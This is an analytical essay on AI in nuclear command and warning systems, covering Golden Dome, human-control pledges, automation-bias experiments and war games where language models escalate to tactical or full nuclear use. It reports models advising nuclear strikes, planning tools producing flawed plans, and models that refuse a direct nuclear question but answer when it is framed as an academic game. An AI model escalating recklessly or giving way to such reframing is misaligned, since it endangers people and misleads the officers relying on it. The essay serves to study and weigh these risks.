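AI was already part of early warning and signal processing by February 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a think tank's account of a workshop with 30 officials and specialists. It gives the example of fusing data from several command centres with "classic" AI, in which programmers write the rules. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Both statements could be true if by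 AI he meant only programs that learn from data. The workshop defined AI broadly enough to cover any task that used to require human intelligence, which would include the work of the Greenland radar that mistook the Moon for an attack in 1960.

### What is in use and what officials want

Military officials have been fairly open about what they want from AI. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on an Air Force and Space Force panel and on earlier remarks by General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM. *On the Precipice* (2026), by Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is another useful survey. These two sources and the workshop suggest the following stages.

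| Task | Public evidence | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal processing | Software has picked out missile plumes and radar echoes since the Cold War | In use |
| Sensor fusion | Rule-based software combines warning data, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to tell missile tracks apart | Older methods in use, newer ones in trials |
| Planning options | Cotton said in 2024 that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled decision support tools | In development |
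| Forecasts of attack preparations | VanHerck's experiments tried this with conventional forces, and Hays lists it as a possible use in NC3 | Proposed for NC3 |
| Message routing | A general described how he "would envision" it | Proposed |
| Maintenance forecasts | A Space Force colonel said AI could predict faults and help plan upgrades | Proposed |

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested using AI to route orders from the president to a crew. If an enemy had compromised some of the links, AI would choose the fastest and safest path. Cotton wanted AI to help with planning, so that he could return with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours if a president asked for something new. He said STRATCOM would never have anything like the computer that nearly starts a war in the film *WarGames*.

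In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM still needed data scientists and suitable computing platforms. Workshop participants thought much of the system was too old to run modern AI. According to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the critical decision points.

Saltini and colleagues nevertheless consider it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has begun. Their evidence includes agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let government nuclear laboratories test their models. But testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons is very different from connecting it to a warning centre. Saltini and colleagues also expect a new Navy data link to use AI, although its manufacturer does not mention any. These are reasonable guesses about where the technology is heading, but weak evidence of what is now in service.

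Much less is publicly known about China and Russia. Saltini and colleagues point out that China could add new technology faster because its command system is simpler and has no Cold War equipment to refit, but this does not show that it has done so. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai researcher, who warned that leaders might doubt an opaque AI system in an emergency. His article suggests that Chinese scholars are debating the issue, but it contains little information about what the armed forces have installed.

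Russia's main known example of automation is still Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system built in Soviet times, whose present condition is uncertain. American officials have also worried about accidents with Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear weapon. Neither system proves that Russia uses machine learning in its warning system. The secrecy is a risk because each side may assume the worst. Workshop participants feared that a government might wrongly believe its opponent had connected automatic launch to its sensors, and act on that belief in a crisis.

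### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would need far more automation than a warning system because it has to intercept missiles as well as detect them. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, as the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* recounts. Software would have to track each object from one sensor to the next, distinguish warheads from decoys, and match each threat to an interceptor that could still reach it. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, promised a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated", according to Edwards's *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (2026).

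Interceptors in orbit that attack missiles during boost would allow the least time for a decision. Suppose a satellite detects a launch after one minute, and the nearest interceptor is 500 kilometres away and flies at six kilometres a second, so it needs 83 seconds to arrive. If the missile's engines burn for three minutes, tracking, identification and the decision to fire have to fit into 37 seconds. If they burn for five, the interceptor must still leave within about three and a half minutes of launch. As with SDI in the 1980s, the interceptors would have to fire before warning crews had finished their assessment, unless those crews worked much faster or leaders had authorised firing in advance.

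This problem is some way off. The first stage of Golden Dome, due in 2028, will mostly connect equipment the Pentagon already owns. It is intended to deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike meant to kill American leaders, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. A second stage, with new sensors and directed-energy weapons, is due in 2035. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that the Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion for prototype orbital interceptors, with flight tests from 2027, a final test in 2029 and possible purchases from 2030. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) says the interceptors would need a vast constellation that does not yet exist.

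In December 2026 Golden Dome had funding and had run some early tests, but no shield was in service. Guetlein said in August that two tests had shown sensors, communications and weapons working together, according to a supportive article from the advocacy group AMAC, *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how often the software produced false tracks or what a person had to approve. In November the programme was spending money from the 2026 budget, and its deputy director said work was continuing, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that did everything in Trump's order.

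The limited first stage could make a crisis safer, because a president who expected to survive a small surprise attack would have less reason to respond before it landed. But if the shield and the warning centres shared the same tracking software, one false track could both trigger the defence and appear to confirm an attack.

### What governments have promised

Almost every official who discusses AI in nuclear command promises that a human will stay in the loop, but these promises differ widely in which parts of the warning chain they cover.

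In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting the American wording on human control at the White House in mid-2021. He says Pentagon staff found it odd and asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions, but they had bigger concerns and let it through. The interview also features Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council.

| Commitment | Key wording | Steps covered |
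| --- | --- | --- |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions | Warning, options, decision and launch order, where an action is "critical" |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement" in actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The same steps, without mentioning AI |
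| US-China statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The leader's decision |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025, Section 1638 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Weapon functions, checking that an order is genuine, and carrying it out |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The use of autonomous weapons, including interceptors |
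| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications | The whole system |

The 2022 commitments are much broader than the statement with China because they include the word "informing." A radar report informs a decision, so under the 2022 commitments a person should be involved if the report is critical. The statement with China covers only the decision itself. Vaddi declined to call it an agreement because the two governments had only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. He still counted it as a success, because China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy.

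American diplomats included the broader wording in a draft declaration on military AI, but Shanahan reports that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. None of these commitments includes a way to verify it.

Section 1638 mainly protects the last part of the command chain, where a president's decision is carried out. It states a policy that carrying out the decision must require "positive human actions" and that AI must not weaken the checks on whether an order is real. It was Congress's clearest statement on the subject, but it sets no test for the software used to warn a president of an incoming attack.

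Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, not warning systems. Its 2023 text requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle. Golden Dome would defend the whole country and does not obviously fit that exemption, so it may need a ruling on how much human judgement is "appropriate" in 37 seconds.

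The General Assembly adopted its resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of them had made a similar promise in 2022. They may have objected that the resolution applied to entire command systems rather than critical actions, or that it referred to eliminating nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 to 5 and set up informal talks in Geneva.

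It is unclear whether the Assembly voted again on the nuclear AI text in 2026. Its disarmament committee backed a Japanese resolution by 150 votes to 7, but that resolution concerned disarmament more generally, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India told the committee in October that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans". India's statement, like the US-China one, covers only that decision.

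The 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further on 4 December by explicitly including early warning when they asked nuclear states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, so none of them accepted this wording, the most complete of the pledges.

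### What a ban on AI launches leaves out

In a hypothetical system, one program classifies a heat source as a missile, a second merges it with radar data, and a third writes a summary for the president. A planning tool then ranks three possible strikes, and the president reads the summary and picks one. This would fully comply with the US-China statement because a human made the decision. But software classified the event as an attack and selected the responses the president saw, and there may have been no time for anyone to check either.

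The 2022 American commitment should do better because it covers actions that inform the decision, but it does not define which actions are critical or what the human has to do. An officer who forwards a report without being able to check it could count as being in the loop. Neuman said a human had to be in the loop because, if someone corrupted the data, there would be no way to tell whether AI's output was right. But a person who saw only the output could not tell either. They would need separate access to the sensors, like the access that exposed NORAD's false alerts.

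A rule for nuclear systems would also not cover AI used in ordinary intelligence work, such as the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship. Shanahan proposes requiring anyone who prepares assessments for nuclear planning to disclose their use of generative AI. This would take little effort and be useful, though it works only if each office that handles an assessment passes the disclosure on.

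There is a similar gap after the decision. Vaddi describes a future president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons find and attack the targets on their own. No American nuclear weapon works like this now. McGuire wants a firm line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, but he expects that once a nuclear war had begun, AI would make many decisions, possibly including nuclear ones.

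### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

McGuire also thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, because it could greatly improve detection and early warning. Hays similarly argues that better software could distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, which was the likely cause of the Soviet false alarm in September 1983. Clearer data would leave time for a longer conference with more people. AI that kept communications working under attack could also reassure leaders that they could still respond later.

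The benefit could be large. The hypothetical satellite system used earlier to explain Bayes' rule detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. If AI cut its false alarms by 90% without missing more attacks, crews would face a frightening false alarm about once in 11 years instead of once in 14 months. The chance that any one alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%, which is still too low to justify a launch.

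A common objection is that there is almost no data from real nuclear crises to train AI on, though this matters more for some tasks than for others. Engineers can measure false alarms fairly well because they have decades of peacetime satellite data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours, they would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of representative data without a false alarm. Replaying old recordings could supply much of this, although a new satellite's data would differ somewhat from an old one's. But there is no recording of a mass nuclear attack. Missile tests provide data on real exhaust plumes, usually one or a few at a time, and data on anything larger has to come from simulations. Data are scarcest for planning tools that predict how an enemy leader will respond, because there have been so few crises to learn from.

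Better software could also undermine dual phenomenology, the requirement for two different kinds of sensor. In the earlier example, when the satellites and an independent radar both raised an alarm, the probability of an attack was 99%. Suppose AI cuts the satellites' false alarms by nine-tenths, but the same model also processes the radar data and repeats one in ten of the remaining errors. The two sensors would then agree on about 10,000 false alarms and 9,801 real attacks, so a confirmed alarm would be right only about half the time, even though each satellite alarm would be more reliable than before. Designers could avoid this by using separate models with separate training data, and by letting crews see each sensor's data before the software combines it.

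An enemy might also deceive the system. It could tamper with training data, feed a sensor signals chosen to mislead the model, or fake a video of a leader announcing an attack. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker will look for inputs on which the model fails. People are easy to deceive too, but identical copies of a model can all fail in the same way at once.

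Even accurate AI could be dangerous if it helped one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, which governments hide so that they can retaliate after an attack. Vaddi sees a possible benefit in better tracking, since the United States might be able to destroy a mobile launcher with a conventional weapon and so need fewer nuclear ones. But a country that expected to lose its missiles would have more reason to fire them early, and its leaders would have less time to check a warning. Su and colleagues warn that such fears could lead states to adopt launch on warning. Golden Dome might have a similar effect if Russia or China believed that it could stop the missiles that survived an American first strike.

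This seems to me the strongest objection, because better engineering makes it worse.

It is also uncertain who would get the minutes that AI saves. Cotton's faster planning could help a president who wanted a smaller response than the prepared plans allowed. Today, an option that takes two hours to prepare is useless against missiles that arrive in 30 minutes. But a president who can have a new strike plan in two minutes may feel pressure to use it, when the lack of a plan would have meant waiting. Workshop participants had the same concern, that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions. Hays therefore recommends showing leaders diplomatic and other non-military choices alongside the strikes, and putting resilience ahead of speed. (He cites the Vincennes as a warning about automation and haste, which fits poorly, since the ship's computer had the airliner's altitude right and the crew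 did not.)

### Proposed tests

The workshop found no agreed American guidance or measurements for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. Several proposals have tried to fill the gap.

The most ambitious comes from Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. They want governments to set a maximum acceptable risk of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million a year, and leave designers to work out how to meet it. The model is civil nuclear power, where American regulators set a goal in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Engineers would draw an event tree, which starts with an error and follows each safeguard that might stop it:

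Risk per year = false threat reports per year × chance that backup systems miss the error × chance that operators miss it × chance that leaders launch because of it

With one false report a year and safeguards that fail 1 time in 100, 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 1,000, the annual risk is 1 in 10 million, which equals the limit. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If operators see the same processed picture as the backup systems, they might miss half of the errors that get past those systems. The annual risk would then be 1 in 200,000, or 50 times the limit.

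Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failures badly, and that countries might be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. I think that is likely, because nobody can measure how often presidents launch on false warnings the way a manufacturer can test a reactor valve thousands of times. The method would still be useful for comparing designs. In this example, giving operators separate evidence reduces the risk fifty-fold, and a designer could see that without knowing how a president would behave.

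A more practical proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. The framework would measure how often a model makes things up when it works with realistic and, if necessary, classified data. Testers would also attack the system and try it with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure. These tests would be much closer to conditions in a real warning centre than a test of the model alone. The proposal's weakness is that it gives the job to STRATCOM, which wants the tools, and to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is also responsible for spreading AI through the department. Hays's call for independent audits would help, provided that the auditors could see classified results and delay a system that failed.

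Experts do not yet agree on which uses of AI are dangerous. Workshop participants rated early warning as lower-risk, while the later memo put it among the uses with much higher stakes. The participants had rule-based fusion in mind and worried more once someone suggested generative AI, which may explain the difference. They also proposed a better test, which was whether a person could check the output in the time available. A maintenance forecast passes easily. A fused missile warning with seven minutes left might pass if the crew could look at the separate sensors, but an AI prediction of how Moscow would respond to a strike almost certainly would not.

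The workshop also recommended comparing AI with other ways to gain time. A president who did not have to decide before the first warheads landed could have hours instead of minutes, without any new software. But waiting would probably mean losing many land-based missiles and, in the view of Chambers and colleagues, some of the deterrent value of a quick launch.

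## 2023 to 2026: experiments on people and models that make military decisions

More time for a decision helps only if people use it to check what a machine has told them. Until recently, there was little evidence on whether soldiers do this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares West Point cadets with the public and describes this comparison as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It also examines the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

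### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The task came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, where people with a little knowledge overrate their understanding.

Participants used the wings and tail of aircraft in pictures to decide whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether its source had been "extensively" tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

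In May 2025, 236 cadets did this task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
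| The same, counting only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. This comparison calls for caution, because guessing between friend and enemy would give a practice score of 50%, and judging by the public's score, many of them had apparently not learned the task or were not trying very hard. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of how well a person understood the task.

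The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the identification task, but such knowledge may affect how far people trust AI.

The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but this knowledge did not predict who made fewer mistakes once the researchers accounted for the other differences. General military training, the way West Point selects its students, or more effort could also explain the result.

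The figures for algorithm aversion are probably too high. The researchers counted aversion whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch, and their totals suggest that this included people who had already given the right answer. Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier trials. The advice should have been right in about half of these, or 258, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of the trials where it was right. Since they had scored 77% during practice, most of those 229 answers were probably right from the start. This way of counting may therefore explain why both groups appeared to reject good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and why cadets appeared no better than the public in this respect.

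(Kahn and colleagues also give the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.)

Whether the advice was attributed to AI or to a human analyst also made little difference. The public switched in 12.1% of cases when it was attributed to AI and 11.1% when it was attributed to an analyst. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment may have measured how readily people take advice in general, rather than a particular tendency to trust machines.

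The survey also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm, the failure that Bloomberg's sources described in the case of the Minab school. The advice was wrong about half the time, and a command would be unlikely to buy a tool that inaccurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews who had spent months with a reliable system, like the Patriot operators who had learned to trust their software, might therefore do worse than the cadets, who spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey.

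Paul Lushenko has studied what people in the American military think about AI. His work includes a 2024 study with Robert Sparrow of cadets and a 2025 conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a hypothetical case to see which ones change people's answers. Kahn and colleagues summarise the results as trust in AI in theory combined with a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight. The cadets of 2025 had similar views. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less likely to believe that it was more accurate than people. These attitudes are encouraging, but an officer who believes in careful oversight may still approve a list of a thousand targets too quickly.

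### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas to see whether software could help battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. It called them the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developers watched crews work without help, then built and tested tools for them within about two weeks.

Nearly all the published results come from the Air Force. Its public affairs staff wrote the accounts of the first trial, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), and the third, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). Officials gave other figures to the trade press, including AFCEA, a military electronics association.

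| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April | Respond to battle problems | Crews with software took one-seventh of the time | Three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate to people's |
| DASH 2, summer | Choose a weapon for each target | Software took about 8 seconds, crews 16 minutes | Officially as accurate as people, but not every plan would have worked |
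| DASH 3, September | Plan courses of action | Software took under a minute, crews about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were usable, against 48% of the crews' |

Breaking Defense (2025) reported the claim that AI in DASH 2 had produced attack plans about 400 times faster than people. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. The software was therefore about 120 times faster at producing a set of plans. The factor of 400 compares the time per plan, which was about 0.8 seconds for the software and 320 seconds for the operators. It counts every plan, including those that would not have worked.

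The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem. The article also reports that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, a commander with 300 options would have 210 valid ones and 90 invalid ones, and would still need somebody to tell them apart.

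None of these accounts defines an error or a valid plan. The closest they come is an example Claude gave The War Zone, in which the software matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. A crew would have to know both the weapon and the weather to notice this mistake.

The example also makes the 97% in DASH 3 harder to interpret. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The tools may have had fewer chances to make the kind of mistake Claude described. The Air Force also compared its best tool with typical crew performance, and it did not publish how many plans it judged, who judged them or whether the judges knew which came from software. Surprisingly, trained crews produced unusable plans more than half the time, perhaps because the standard gave a lot of weight to details such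 as fuel and timing, which a computer can calculate easily.

The trial's director said that his team had seen no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors. A hurried reviewer is most likely to miss errors of this kind, and none of the published results shows how often crews caught a bad plan. One participant in DASH 3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the software's answers were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in it. Her increased trust could be sensible if she could easily see what the answers were missing.

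The software is fast enough that it would probably still save time if crews checked its plans carefully. A crew that spent five minutes reviewing a plan the software made in one minute would finish in about a third of the 19 minutes that planning by hand took. But the Air Force has not published a comparison that includes review time, and one would be much more useful than the speed of the software alone.

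### A nuclear crisis with models as leaders

Kenneth Payne of King's College London removed people from the experiment altogether. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. A turn worked as follows:

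1. Each model assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war.
4. The program revealed both actions and moved territory towards the side that had chosen the more forceful one.
5. After a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, which replaced the action with a more extreme one.

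A side won outright if it gained enough territory. Otherwise the game ended at a turn limit.

Payne's best-known figure, 95%, refers to two different results in the paper. In 95% of games, or 20 of the 21, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning alerts, posturing or demonstrations that did not use a weapon against the enemy. At least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The models therefore did more than make threats, but neither result means that 95% of games ended in full nuclear war.

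Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to full nuclear war. Since Payne included these accidents in his count of nuclear wars, his count of tactical nuclear use probably includes accidents too.

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other became less forceful only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. The median of its most extreme action in each game also rose, from nuclear posturing in open-ended games to beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack in games with a deadline. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore not be restrained in another. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he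 could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The more forceful side gained territory, and territory decided who won, so a model that kept making concessions would normally lose. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and very willing to take risks. A model that played this character well would look dangerous even if it would have given a real commander cautious advice. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each kept its own style whichever leader it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how much of the escalation came from the game.

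Payne's game is even weaker evidence about human commanders who get advice from software. A commander can ask for evidence, consult other people or reject the advice, and fears the consequences of a nuclear war. In the game, nobody could overrule a model, and no model had anything to lose. To learn how such advice affects people, researchers would need to compare how officers handle the same crisis with and without it. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results are a reason to examine the models' advice closely, but they do not predict what a president would do with it.

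### Whether other tests agree

No replication of Payne's game on newer models appears to have been published. Other experiments have asked related questions in different ways.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the earliest experiments, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had several older models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One version of GPT-4 justified a full nuclear attack with "I just want to have peace in the world." That version had not been trained to align with human preferences, so it is a poor guide to the models a company would sell to an armed force.

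*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

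Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. The nuclear-use rates are not directly comparable with Payne's 95%, which is a share of games rather than answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. That is still well below 95%, probably in part because of the incentives in Payne's game and the way each side responded to the other.

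The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited those policies.

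Fixed options leave out some of what an adviser might say. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 14 of the 24 arms control answers. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options had not allowed. The main test would have counted some of those answers as refusals to cooperate.

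Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of nine rounds in a game between two countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and asked for the next move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in a planning tool that described the choice differently.

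These experiments mostly compare models with one another. A 2024 war game by Lamparth and colleagues about a conflict between the United States and China instead compared models with national security experts, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The experts did not receive advice from the models. Jensen and colleagues recommend that later studies collect experts' answers to their scenarios and test whether a model's tendencies change what people decide.

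### Training, first judgements and displayed uncertainty

The cadets' results are consistent with training reducing automation bias, but nobody assigned people to training at random. In a fairer test, researchers would teach a randomly chosen half of a class how an advice tool fails, teach the other half something else, and give both groups the same task.

Making a judgement before seeing the machine's advice should also help, because it gives people something to compare the advice with. Everyone in the aircraft experiment did this, so there was no comparison group to measure how much it helped. Members of the public still followed bad advice in 18% of the trials in which they received it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify an answer independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could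 make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

The effect of displaying uncertainty has been only partly tested. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Cadets evidently noticed the label, but it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so following it could not make them more accurate. A useful display would have to give a reliable estimate of how uncertain each answer was.

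Asking a model the same question several times is an easy way to reveal some of its uncertainty. If the answers differ, an officer has a good reason not to rely on any one of them. If they agree, that is only weak evidence that they are right, because the model may repeat the same mistake. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same answer all five times for 72% of prompts, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

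### Months of use, lost skills and real stakes

None of these experiments followed people through months of daily work with a tool. DASH trials lasted about two weeks. Nobody measured whether crews became worse at working without the software, although Bainbridge had warned of this in 1983. To find out, a command could test its crews without the software, test them the same way after six months of using it, and compare them with crews that kept planning by hand.

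The experiments also used unclassified material. Real reports are full of abbreviations that a commercial model may not have seen, a risk that DASH's director acknowledged. Officers may also have to judge a summary of secret sources that they are not allowed to read. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Good results do not always carry over either. The cadets' skill at rejecting a wrong label is weak evidence of whether they would have caught the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship.

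The stakes were also low. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for taking part, and wrong answers put no lives at risk. In a war, people might check more carefully, or they might have less time and be more afraid of rejecting a correct warning. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

Even a longer trial could miss rare errors. If a tool gave bad advice once in 1,000 decisions and a crew made 100 decisions a day, ten days would produce one bad recommendation on average. A crew that never checked anything would have a 37% chance of encountering none and finishing with a perfect record. Researchers could instead plant errors in an exercise and count how many the crew caught, but they would have to keep the false data out of the live system, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.
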